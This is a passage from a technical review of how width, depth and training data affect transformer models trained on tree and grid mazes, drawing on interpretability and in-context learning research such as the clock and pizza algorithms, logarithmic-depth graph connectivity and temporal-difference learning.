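
For independent examples, $k_2$ is 1 and no information is lost. With the 128 examples and noise of 0.01 from their experiments, a correlation of 0.5 between each input and the next raises $k_2$ to about 1.66. The context is then as informative as about 77 independent examples. With a correlation of 0.8, it is as informative as only about 29. Information is lost because successive inputs point in similar directions, so their labels keep measuring the same parts of $w$.

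Prediction error falls when the query is also correlated with the context, because the most recent examples resemble the query. The improvement was modest for linear attention, which omits the softmax, and much larger for softmax attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax attention can concentrate on the examples most relevant to the query, while linear attention has to compress the context into overall averages.

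Their formula comes from a simplified linear-attention model and assumes that correlations fade over a span much shorter than the context. It also describes correlation between positions in a sequence, whereas the correlation between Fang and Rajan's codes depends on distance in the maze, so two memories recorded hundreds of steps apart have similar codes if they come from neighbouring states.

A random walk turns spatial correlation between stimuli into sequential correlation, because each step leads to a neighbour. With $\sigma = 0.5$, successive states have a similarity of about 0.80. After two steps, an agent well inside the tree is back where it started with probability 1/3 and two steps away otherwise, so the average similarity is about $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times 0.55 = 0.70$. With $\sigma = 0$, the similarity between successive states drops to zero, but the average after two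 steps falls only to 1/3, because an agent that returns to a state receives exactly the same code. Successive memory tokens also share a state, since each step begins where the last one ended. The context is therefore still correlated in the variant with uncorrelated stimuli.

The maze model uses softmax attention, and its query is a place in the same maze as its memories, so the baseline resembles the case in which Letey and colleagues found the larger gain. Removing the spatial correlation would remove some of that gain but also make the memories less redundant, and we can't tell from regression theory which effect is bigger in a maze. The same number of memory tokens may therefore help one model more than the other. The variant's branches may be less clear because its stimuli no longer provide a layout, or because it needs more steps to work one out. Plotting both models over a range of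 context lengths would help to distinguish these explanations, since in the second case the variant's branches should become clearer as its context grows.

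## Doubling the width

Fang and Rajan also trained tree-maze models with a width of 1,024, twice the baseline's 512. They call the width the "encoding dimension", but it is separate from the length of the stimulus codes that represent the states. Those codes still had 10 entries, so the wider model received the same information as the baseline but had more dimensions in which to process it.

### What changes along with the width

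Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. In a standard layer of width $d$, attention uses four $d \times d$ tables of weights: one each for the queries, keys and values, and one to combine the outputs of the heads. The feed-forward network expands each vector to $4d$ numbers and shrinks it back, which takes another $8d^2$ weights. That makes about $12d^2$ per layer:

$$3 \times 12 \times 512^2 \approx 9.4 \text{ million}, \qquad 3 \times 12 \times 1024^2 \approx 37.7 \text{ million}$$

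Fang and Rajan also trained a model with a width of 1,024 and four layers, which has about 50 million.

The attention heads also have to change in size or number. The baseline has four heads with 128 dimensions each. The wider model could have four heads with 256 dimensions each, or eight with 128, which would let it run twice as many lookups in parallel. Fang and Rajan don't say in the paper which they chose, though four heads is the default.

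Larger heads can make attention sharper. The attention formula divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because the dot products of random vectors typically grow with $\sqrt{d_k}$. But training aligns the queries and keys that should match, and the dot products of aligned vectors grow in proportion to $d_k$. Doubling $d_k$ could therefore raise the scores by a factor of about 1.4. A memory that scored 3 points higher than another in the baseline would get about 20 times as much attention weight. Doubling $d_k$ could widen that gap to about 4.2 points, which would give it about 70 times as much. The wider model could therefore concentrate on fewer memories while running the same algorithm.

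### Learning rates and feature learning

Width also affects how far the network's features (the quantities its internal units respond to) move during training. Suppose that a unit adds up $n$ inputs $x_j$, each multiplied by a weight $W_j$. Fang and Rajan used Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, however large or small the gradient is. If the changes all push the sum in the same direction, the unit's value moves by about

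$$\eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| \approx \eta\, n\, |x|$$

where $|x|$ is the typical size of an input. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and inputs of size 1, that is about 0.05 per step at a width of 512 and 0.10 at 1,024. The paper describes the wider model as the default with only the encoding dimension changed, so it presumably used the baseline's learning rate. Its features may then have moved about twice as far per step.

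Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't fully solve this, because different layers need different corrections. It can also cause the opposite problem, where the features hardly change. In the usual mathematical treatments of infinitely wide networks, the features don't change at all, and the network fits its data by recombining the random features it started with. We shouldn't expect a mechanism that depends on learned features to survive in that limit.

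The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates so that features change by a similar amount at every width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) worked out the rules for Adam. The learning rate for the internal weight tables is inversely proportional to the width, so doubling the maze model's width would lower that rate from 0.0001 to 0.00005. The rules also shrink the initial output weights and divide attention scores by $d_k$ instead of its square root, which removes the sharpening described above. The paper aimed to let engineers tune the settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. The same rules make interpretability comparisons between widths fairer.

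Networks of different widths tend to agree when trained under muP. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained image networks and transformers of many widths this way, keeping the number of attention heads fixed. They compared losses, predictions on individual test examples and internal representations. As width grew, the kernel alignment between each network and the widest one rose towards 1, and the transformers' attention patterns became nearly identical. The agreement was much weaker without muP.

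The width a network needed depended on the task. A width of 128 was enough for a simple image task, but the much harder ImageNet needed about 512, and transformers trained on a single pass of Wikipedia text needed about 4,000. Differences also grew over training, and the narrower networks fell behind first. Nobody has established how wide a network the tree maze needs, so we can't assume that 512 is enough.

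Repeated data also complicates comparisons between widths. Vyas and colleagues got their clearest results when every training step used fresh data. When they made many passes over 200,000 images, training losses still differed between widths, even among the widest networks they tried, but the differences on test images nearly vanished. With 50,000 images, half of them mislabelled, test results differed too, and some groups of narrower networks did better than groups of wider ones.

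The baseline maze model made 50 passes over a fixed set of tasks. In some of its training examples, the context has not yet reached the reward, so it contains no clue to which fork leads there. A network can get these examples reliably right only by memorising them, as it would have to with wrong labels. A wider model has more capacity to memorise. Validation on new mazes would show whether memorising hurts performance, but not whether it changes the representations.

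### Large networks and small datasets

In 2021, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith compared image networks of different widths and depths in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* They measured the kernel alignment between every pair of layers within a network. In networks that were large relative to their training set, long runs of neighbouring layers had nearly identical representations, a pattern they called block structure. Shrinking the training set could produce the same pattern in a smaller network. Networks of different sizes often had similar representations outside the blocks, but the representations inside the blocks differed from network to network.

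In a 2022 follow-up paper, the same three researchers traced the blocks to a small number of images that shared a simple property, such as background colour, and produced unusually large activity. These images dominated the first principal component, and therefore the alignment score, through many layers. The images responsible could change with the seed. The blocks were thus partly a result of how kernel alignment weights its data, because a few very long vectors can outweigh all the others.

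A three-layer model has little room for a block of similar layers, but a few states could still dominate its scores. The reward state is an obvious candidate, since Fang and Rajan noticed that reward information sometimes pushes it away from the others in their plots. If that effect were stronger at a width of 1,024, both the plot and the alignment score could change even if the other states kept the same layout. Rescaling every state's vector to the same length, or leaving out the reward state, would be an easy check. Extra dimensions also bias kernel alignment upward, but this is a smaller worry because going from 512 to 1,024 would raise the score of random codes in the tree only from about 0.60 to 0.63.

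### What the training curves can show

Fang and Rajan report only training curves for the two wider models. They write that they "did not find much improvement" in these and similar runs. This addresses whether a bigger model would do better, and it is a reasonable case for analysing the smaller one.

The format of the curves suggests that the wider models were trained with the same five seeds and two dropout levels as the baseline. If the weights were kept, the missing analyses could be run without further training.

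Loss depends only on a model's outputs, so two models with matching loss curves may compute those outputs differently. Matching curves would be at least weak evidence of a shared solution if small networks trained on the same task in the same way probably learn the same one. The best-known test of that assumption uses a task much simpler than a maze.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 5 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers this way on a clock with 59 hours. They argued that the networks used two different algorithms.

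Both algorithms first place each number on a circle. On a clock with $p$ hours, number $a$ goes to the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number learned in training. The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues found earlier, adds the two angles and gets the answer from their sum. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do.

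The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 1 is 15 degrees clockwise from the top. The midpoint of 8 and 5 is at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. All pairs that add up to 1 on the clock have their midpoints on this line, and every other answer has its own line. Doubling the angle turns both 15 and 195 degrees into 30, the position of 1. A network can approximate this doubling without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value.

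The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ the following scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is small for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. It is zero for 1 and 7 on an ordinary clock, so the pizza score can't distinguish the correct answer from the others. Networks solve this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

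Zhong and colleagues compared a network with normal attention to one with constant attention, which simply added the two numbers' vectors. Both solved the task perfectly. When the researchers kept only the three main circles, the normal network still got every sum right, but the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle, it got 32.8%.

Two measures sort networks automatically by the algorithm they use. The first compares the effects on the output of small changes to each of the two inputs. These effects should match in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two vectors, but generally not in the clock algorithm. The match was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the normal one. The second measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85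 for the normal one.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512, mixing normal and constant attention in varying proportions. With mostly constant attention the networks looked like pizzas, and with mostly normal attention they looked like clocks. The change was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to become clocks. Increasing the width alone could therefore turn a clock into a pizza, with perfect accuracy before and after. They suggest this is because a wider network's linear layers are more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. After several attempts, they also found a pizza at a width of 1,024 with fully normal attention.

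There are two reasons for caution about the width effect. First, all the transformers in the main experiments had the same learning rate, so the wider ones probably differed in how far their features moved as well as in capacity. Second, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks placed their numbers on clear circles. The rest did something else, so the boundary between clock and pizza doesn't describe them.

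### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both as versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the theorem implies that 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows down the answer, and together they determine it. In the networks, each circle similarly favours a set of nearby answers, and the correct one is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern across architectures, depths and many training settings.

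They also varied the size of the feed-forward layer from 512 to 16,384 units, training 500 networks of each type at each size. A simple wave described the units better as the layer grew, so the finding became cleaner. But they kept the internal vectors at 128 dimensions, so this is a different kind of width from the one Zhong and colleagues varied and Fang and Rajan doubled.

The shared description is also very broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the proof that a unit favours a set of nearby answers works for any unit that follows a wave. Two networks with wave-like units are therefore almost guaranteed to share this description.

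A more direct reply came from Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They found that most units in the first feed-forward layer, in both kinds of network, receive an input close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

where $\phi$ differs from unit to unit. The right-hand side depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the sum of their positions on the circle, which is what the pizza algorithm uses. If all the units have this form, the clock's representation can't occur. They checked trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, as well as 703 new ones of each type. In the published "clock", two principal components explained over 99% of the variation within a group of units, and the plot was a pizza-like disc.

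They also compared where in the input space the units were most active. The two kinds of transformer differed by about 0.03 on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. Each differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network have much the same first-layer representation, but some differences remain. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the older measure of matching input effects, the distance between the two kinds was 0.78, which their table labels a very strong difference. Some units in the normal-attention networks also contained a term that depends directly on $a + b$, as the clock algorithm requires. They interpret this as attention doing a little multiplication alongside the main computation. On that view, the "clock" networks use the pizza algorithm with some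 of the clock algorithm mixed in, and the older measures track how much is mixed in.

Neither reply repeated the experiment in which Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the internal vectors, so the width effect could be a switch between algorithms or a gradual change in the components of one algorithm. Either way, a researcher who assumed that one network's details held at every width would be wrong about some widths, and measuring accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

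The maze model probably can't make the same switch. Constant attention loses little when there are only two numbers to add, but a constant average over hundreds of memories would hide the few that matter. A wider maze model could still divide the work differently between its memory tokens and its query token, either by storing fuller results in advance or by using its sharper attention to look up more after the query arrives. The finding that intermediate results are stored in memory might then hold at both widths, even if one model depended on those results far more than the other. Detecting this would require repeating the masking experiments at a width of 1,024 and comparing how much each mask raises the loss, not just whether it does.

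## Adding layers

Adding layers gives a transformer more rounds of attention, whereas doubling the width increases the capacity of each round. This can make new algorithms available, because some ways of finding a route need a minimum number of rounds. Fang and Rajan trained a tree-maze model with six layers instead of three and repeated their attribution and representation analyses on it. Of their variants, this one best tests whether the baseline's lack of planning is due to the task or only to its small number of layers.

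### How far a model can follow a route

The query token can read the memory tokens once per layer. If it follows a route one step at a time, the first layer retrieves a memory of leaving the agent's current state, and that memory contains the next state. The second layer retrieves a memory of leaving that next state, and so on, so three layers cover three steps. The goal in the tree is always at a dead end, so only 5 of the other 126 states are within three steps of it, and the longest routes have 12 steps. The three-layer baseline therefore could not have planned most of its routes this way, however long it was trained.

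A faster method is for the memory tokens to join their steps in parallel. Suppose a corridor has states numbered from 0 to 7, with the agent at 0 and one memory token for each step. In the first layer, each memory token reads the token that continues its route and then covers two steps. After the second layer it covers four. The query token moves one step in layer 1, while the memory tokens still cover one step each, then two steps in layer 2 and four in layer 3, which takes it to state 7. With $L$ layers it can move $2^L - 1$ steps, so six layers would take it 63.

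Causal attention makes this harder because a memory token can attend only to earlier ones. It can add the next part of a route only if the agent recorded that part first. An agent that wanders back and forth will often, but not always, have done so.

### Theory on logarithmic depth

If each layer doubles the reach, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the distance. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved more generally that a transformer can sort the nodes of a graph into connected groups with a number of layers of order $\log D$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two nodes in the same group. The proof lets the width grow slowly with the size of the graph and lets the model apply any function to each token's contents. The argument that this depth is also necessary relies on an unproved conjecture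 that no much faster parallel procedure can tell one large ring from two rings of half the size. Sanford and colleagues also studied a task in which the model has to make $k$ lookups in a row, each starting from the result of the one before. They proved that depth of order $\log k$ is both sufficient and necessary for this task in a model of reasonable size, and they found the same threshold in transformers they trained on it.

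"Of order $\log D$" leaves out the constants, which matter a great deal when choosing between three layers and six. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a construction that decides whether nodes in a graph are connected. It uses 32 layers for graphs of up to 128 nodes, about the size of the tree maze, and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion. That is two layers for every doubling of the number of nodes, plus a fixed 18. The construction repeats one block of layers and assumes an idealised attention that puts all its weight on the best-matching tokens. It guarantees nothing for a six-layer model, though a trained network may find a solution that needs fewer layers than a construction designed for a proof. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that width is a poor substitute for depth here, since it would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of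 the input.

The sharpest result is for a simplified transformer. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that $L$ layers can handle distances of up to $3^L$ and, if the attention weights are not negative, no further. Each layer can triple the reach because attention both compares nodes and copies information between them. Suppose that each node's vector lists all the nodes within $k$ steps of it. If two nodes' lists overlap, the nodes are at most $2k$ steps apart. When the first node copies the second one's list, it gains nodes up to $k$ steps further away, so its own list can now reach $3k$ steps. In experiments, two-layer versions were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer versions on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer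 also had a limit of 9 steps.

The table gives each method's reach and the number of tree states close enough to a goal for the method to work.

| Layers | One step per layer | Joining segments | Limit for the simplified transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 steps, 5 states | 7 steps, 28 states | 27 steps, all 126 |
| 4 | 4 steps, 9 states | 15 steps, all 126 | 81 steps, all 126 |
| 6 | 6 steps, 21 states | 63 steps, all 126 | 729 steps, all 126 |

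The last column shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the maze model, because Ye and colleagues gave their networks a complete table of which nodes are adjacent and let every node read every other. The maze model has to work out the adjacencies from its memories, under causal attention, and then choose a move instead of answering yes or no. But 27 exceeds 12 by enough that we can't say three layers make planning impossible. Three layers do rule out planning one step per layer on most routes, and planning by joining segments on about three quarters of routes. To that extent, the baseline's failure to plan may reflect its depth.

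This explanation works less well for the gridworld. No two states there are more than eight steps apart, so joining segments in three layers would cover every route except those between opposite corners. But Fang and Rajan found no sign of path planning there either.

### The six-layer model

The first layer of the six-layer model looks disorganised, and the two branches appear in the middle layers instead. The last layer's structure is hard to interpret, as in the baseline. Attribution again concentrates on memories near the query and near the goal.

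The move to later layers is not surprising. A three-layer model has to start organising its states in the first layer because it has only two more in which to use the result, whereas a six-layer model can start later. The later start is therefore compatible with the same algorithm, but also with a different one that uses the first layer for something else.

In comparing mazes, Fang and Rajan write that representations of the same state align better in the "early and late layers of the model", but they almost certainly mean the early and late levels of the tree, near the entrance and the dead ends. The figure they refer to groups the scores by maze level, and its counterpart for the baseline averages over the network's layers. The baseline's alignment was also strongest near the entrance and the dead ends. Read literally, the sentence would mean that a disorganised first layer is one of the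 best aligned, which would be a new and puzzling result.

The attribution result matters more for the question of planning. This model has enough layers to join segments along any route in the maze, yet memories in the middle of a route still score low, so lack of depth is no longer a good explanation for the low scores. The reference input is still a good one, because zeroing only the actions also gives some planners low mid-route scores.

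Masking would be more conclusive, but the test has to change with depth. The longest route needs only four layers of joining, so a six-layer planner would have two to spare, and blocking the query token's access to a memory in one layer at a time might not affect performance. It would be better to block access to the middle memories in all six layers at once. Even that could miss part of the process. In the corridor, the query token picks up new segments at states 0, 1 and 3, and the memory tokens do the rest of the joining among themselves. Because the query comes last, they must do this without any information about where the agent is. Such a planner would look up a route at decision time and also rely on stored intermediate results, so both descriptions can apply to a deep model.

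Depth also changes how a model could compute the tags that Fang and Rajan propose for the path from the root to the reward. Memory tokens can usefully exchange information in every layer except the last. The memory of reaching the reward can be tagged without any exchange because it contains the reward. If the tag then passes up the path one link per layer, a three-layer model can tag three of the six links, and a six-layer model has just enough layers to tag all six. The deeper model could therefore tag the whole path one link at a time, while the three-layer baseline would need some shortcut. A decoder could find the tags in both models, and their attribution plots might look the same.

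A deeper model also may not use its extra reach. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs and got almost perfect accuracy on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains, accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the distances were within the model's reach, and adding layers did not help. The networks had learned to guess that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. The training data encouraged this because it included pairs too far apart for the networks to connect in any other way. In the tree maze, moving towards the root is a similar shortcut. It is correct at all but a handful of states, so a six-layer model may learn it even if the model is deep enough to plan.

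### Matching layers between models

Before we can say whether a finding moved to a different layer, we have to decide which layers in the two models correspond. The simplest rule matches layers by absolute position, pairing layer 1 with layer 1. It suits claims about how far information can have travelled, because that depends on how many rounds of attention have taken place. The rule leaves the last three layers of the six-layer model without a counterpart.

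Matching layers by relative position pairs those that are the same fraction of the way through each model, so the baseline's layers 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the deeper model's layers 2, 4 and 6. This makes more sense if both models go through similar stages and the deeper one uses more layers for each. Training doesn't force this, and the deeper model could just as well use four layers for the first stage and one for each of the others.

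The third option is to compare activity. A researcher would give both models the same mazes, stimuli and memories, compute the kernel alignment between each layer of one and each layer of the other, and look for the best match among the 18 scores. There are 20 ways to match the baseline's three layers, in order, with three of the six, and the best of 20 will look good partly by chance. It would be safer to choose the match on some mazes and test it on others. The test should also use a property other than layout, because the layers were chosen for their similar layouts.

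The rule for matching layers can determine whether a finding survives. If layers are matched by absolute position, the claim that the branches are visible in the first layer fails. If they are matched by relative position, the result depends on how clear the branches are in layer 2 of the deeper model. If they are matched by similarity of layout, the claim can hardly fail. Masking raises the same problem, since the gridworld result about layer 2 could be tested on layer 2, layer 4 or whichever layer has the most similar activity. The attribution result needs no matching, because the scores run from the input to the output. A claim that the branches appear somewhere in the network also needs none, though a deeper network offers more places to find them.

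### What each layer adds in temporal-difference learning

In one case researchers can say exactly what an extra layer does. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained small transformers to estimate the value of states from a record of steps and rewards. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to do this, and a close relative of Q-learning. It estimates the value of a state with feature vector $\phi$ as $w^{T}\phi$, and improves the weights $w$ by comparing each state's estimate with the reward plus the estimate for the next state:

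$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^{T}\phi_{j+1} - w_l^{T}\phi_j\right)\phi_j$$

Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with linear attention can carry out exactly one such update per layer, so $l$ is the layer number. The network's own weights stay fixed, and $w$ is only implicit in its activity. They then trained a three-layer network with the same weights in every layer on thousands of random tasks, and its weights came to match the construction closely.

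Suppose three states, A, B and C, come in a row, with a reward of 1 for the step out of C and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each state has its own entry in $w$, all entries start at zero, and each update moves a value all the way to its target. The first layer sets the value of C to 1, the second sets B to 0.9, and the third sets A to 0.81. Value spreads back one step per layer, so in a three-layer network, any state more than three steps from the reward still has a value of zero at the output.

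This is relevant to an argument Fang and Rajan make against value-based learning. In the tree mazes, they could decode value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, and they argue correctly that so short a gradient can't guide an agent across the whole maze. But three layers of temporal-difference learning would produce a gradient of about that length. The match may be a coincidence, since their best decoding was for a discount of 0.4, which makes values tiny beyond two steps anyway. Decoding value in the six-layer model could separate the two explanations, because temporal-difference learning would extend the range to about six steps. No published result for that model includes value decoding.

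A one-layer network may not show the comparison between a state and its successor that defines temporal-difference learning. A single layer performs only the first update, when all estimates are zero, so the comparison terms vanish and only the reward remains. The one-layer networks of Wang and colleagues learned weights that leave out the next state altogether, whereas networks with two, three or four layers learned the full comparison.

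These networks estimated values, whereas the maze model learned to predict the best move. Most of the results are also for linear attention. Wang and colleagues found that the algorithm did not emerge when every training task had the same transitions between states, as the gridworld tasks do, so there is less reason to expect the algorithm in the gridworld than in the trees.

### Different predictors at different depths

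An earlier study found that depth can change a model's answers as well as its internal workings. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on linear regression problems given in context and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods.

One example distinguishes three of these methods. Suppose the rule is $y = wx$ and the only data point is $x = 2$, $y = 2$. Ordinary least squares fits the point exactly, with $w = 1$. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, and with a penalty of $w^2$ it gives $w = 0.8$. One step of gradient descent from zero, with a step size of 0.05, reaches only $w = 0.4$.

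On problems with eight dimensions and too few examples to determine the answer, one-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Least squares was the best available answer because the data had no noise, so the shallower models presumably fell short because they lacked the computation to reach it.

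The comparison doesn't isolate depth, because Akyürek and colleagues chose the best width and number of heads separately for each depth. It also covers only what the models predicted, not how they computed it. Still, the two-layer and eight-layer models matched different predictors. Akyürek and colleagues tested no depths between four and eight layers, so their results don't show which predictor a six-layer model would have matched.

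### When depth helps and when it doesn't

Adding layers usually adds capacity too, so an improvement may not come from the extra rounds. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, separate the two by fixing a communication budget. Their models also do regression, with a hidden vector $\theta$ that changes between contexts. In each layer, the tokens can pool only a limited number of measurements of $\theta$. A budget of eight might mean one layer with eight measurements, or eight layers with one each. The deep model's only advantage is that it can base each measurement on the earlier ones.

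That advantage is worth nothing if $\theta$ comes from a Gaussian distribution. For a single number with variance $c$, measured with noise of variance $\tau^2$, the remaining uncertainty is

$$\frac{c\,\tau^2}{c+\tau^2}$$

and the measured value doesn't appear in it. With both variances equal to 1, the uncertainty falls to 0.5 whether the measurement comes out high or low. The same is true with many dimensions, so the best set of measurements is known in advance and one layer can make them all.

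Raj and Reddy then built a distribution for which measurement outcomes do matter. It uses a binary tree with eight levels of branching, and each of the 255 branching points has its own coordinate. To generate $\theta$, they pick one of the 256 end points at random and follow the path to it from the root. Each coordinate on the path is positive or negative, depending on which way the path turns there, and all other coordinates are zero. A deep model can measure the root's coordinate, use its sign to choose which coordinate to measure next, and continue down the path with one measurement per level.

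A one-layer model has to choose each measurement without seeing the results of earlier ones. Measuring every coordinate separately would take 255 measurements. The model can use fewer by summing all the coordinates on a level, since only one is nonzero and the sign of the sum gives the turn. But the sum also includes the noise from every coordinate on that level, and the lowest level has 128 coordinates. With the noise in the experiments, this method can resolve about 2.8 levels, compared with about 5.6 for the adaptive method.

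Trained networks behaved much as the theory predicted. On the Gaussian problem, deep and shallow models had about the same error. On the tree problem, the deep models did better once the budget exceeded about three measurements, but not as well as the adaptive strategy would allow.

Lower error alone doesn't prove that the deep models were following the tree, so Raj and Reddy tested this by patching, which means inserting activity from one run into another. They ran an eight-layer model on a donor context from one end point and recorded the keys, which determine what each layer measures. They then ran the model on a context from a different end point, replacing its keys with the donor's from some layer onwards. If the model's measurements depend on following a path through the tree, the donor's keys should produce the wrong measurements wherever the two paths differ. The error was large when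 the paths separated near the root and the swap began in an early layer, but it hardly changed when the end points were close together or the swap began late.

A similar test would suit the tree maze, where finding one dead end among 64 also takes six two-way choices. A researcher could record the memory tokens' keys in a run with the reward in the left half, insert them from a given layer onwards into a run with the reward in the right half, and measure how much the loss rises. Repeating this from each starting layer would give a curve for each model, and the curves for the three-layer and six-layer models could be compared without pairing individual layers.

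Depth may help the maze model less than it helped the models in these experiments. Raj and Reddy found the same gap between deep and shallow models with ordinary softmax attention, but they point out that softmax lets a head retrieve a different summary for each query, so the budget is no longer strictly fixed. Their heads each passed on a single number, while the maze model has four heads per layer with 128 dimensions each, so careful selection of measurements matters much less.

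## Enlarging and diversifying the training data

Width and depth limit what a transformer can compute, but the training data also affects which of the possible solutions it learns. Fang and Rajan trained one tree-maze variant on twice as much data and another, using a single seed, for 250 epochs (passes over the training set) instead of 50. They report only training curves for both variants.

### What a doubled training set adds

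A larger training run can contain more tasks, more varied tasks or more training steps. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) distinguishes the first two in reinforcement learning, where an agent may train on many environments from a narrow distribution or a few from a broad one.

Every gridworld task has the same 25 states and moves, and only the stimulus codes, the goal and the record of exploration change. Fang and Rajan used 21 of the cells as goals in training and kept two for validation and two for testing. A random sample of 200 training tasks would almost certainly include all 21 goals, so doubling any larger set would add new stimulus codes and exploration records but no new goals. The tests on new goals cover only two cells.

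The tree mazes also vary in shape. Fang and Rajan generated each training tree at random, with a branching probability of 0.9. If this means that each state above the bottom level has a 90% chance of having two children and otherwise has none, there are about 210 billion possible trees. Those that reach the seventh level, as Fang and Rajan required, would have about 85 states on average. Doubling the training set can therefore add many new shapes. Fang and Rajan excluded the full 127-state tree from training and used it for testing, so the tree model, unlike the gridworld model, has to navigate a maze shape that was not in its training data.

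Doubling the training data doesn't broaden the distribution, though. The new trees still average about 85 states, and the full tree remains at the edge of what the model trains on. Broadening the distribution would require varying the branching probability.

If the number of epochs stayed at 50, doubling the number of tasks also doubled the number of weight updates, and either change could cause a difference from the baseline. The 250-epoch run makes five times as many updates on the same tasks, but the model has more opportunity to memorise them because it receives each one 250 times.

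### Memorising and generalising in regression

In 2023 Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on the in-context regression problem described earlier, using different numbers of tasks. According to the summary in *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (2025), a model trained on too few tasks struggles with new ones, but a model trained on more than a critical number approaches the best linear estimator.

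Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, write out the ideal strategy for a model that has memorised its training tasks $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$ It weights each one by how well it fits the examples, and averages them:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\beta_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\sum_i \left(y_i - \beta_t^{T} x_i\right)^2\right)$$

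where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose that $\beta$ is a single number, that training contained only the tasks $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, and that $\varepsilon^2 = 0.25$. A new task has $\beta = 0.4$, and the context holds one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.4$. The memorising estimate is 0.92, because 1 fits much better than $-1$. After ten such examples it is 1.00, so more evidence has made it worse. Ridge regression, which is the best strategy when $\beta$ could be any number from a normal distribution, gives 0.32 after one example and 0.39 after ten.

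*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in other settings, including one based on drawing balls from urns. A model's predictions can show which strategy it follows, but not how it carries out that strategy.

### Four strategies for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, worked out the mechanisms for a different task, predicting each next state in sequences generated by Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a 10 by 10 table holds its probabilities. They drew $K$ tables at random and trained two-layer transformers, 64 dimensions wide, on sequences of up to 256 states. They generated fresh sequences throughout training but kept the same $K$ tables, so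 a model could memorise the tables but not the sequences.

A model can generalise, by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself, or memorise, by recognising which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and retrieving its table. In either case it can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. Suppose that the current state has occurred $n$ times before and that state B has followed it $m$ times. Generalising from pairs gives B a probability of

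$$\frac{m+1}{n+10}$$

With $n = 20$ and $m = 12$, that is about 0.43. A model that memorises would use the pairs to identify the chain, then give B the probability in that chain's table.

Both strategies are in-context learning, because the model has to work out from its input which chain produced it. Memorising needs less evidence. An ideal memoriser that uses pairs nearly reaches its best accuracy after about 100 states, while generalising from pairs takes about 10,000 states to become comparably accurate.

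Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit for each strategy by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed.

| Strategy | Circuit |
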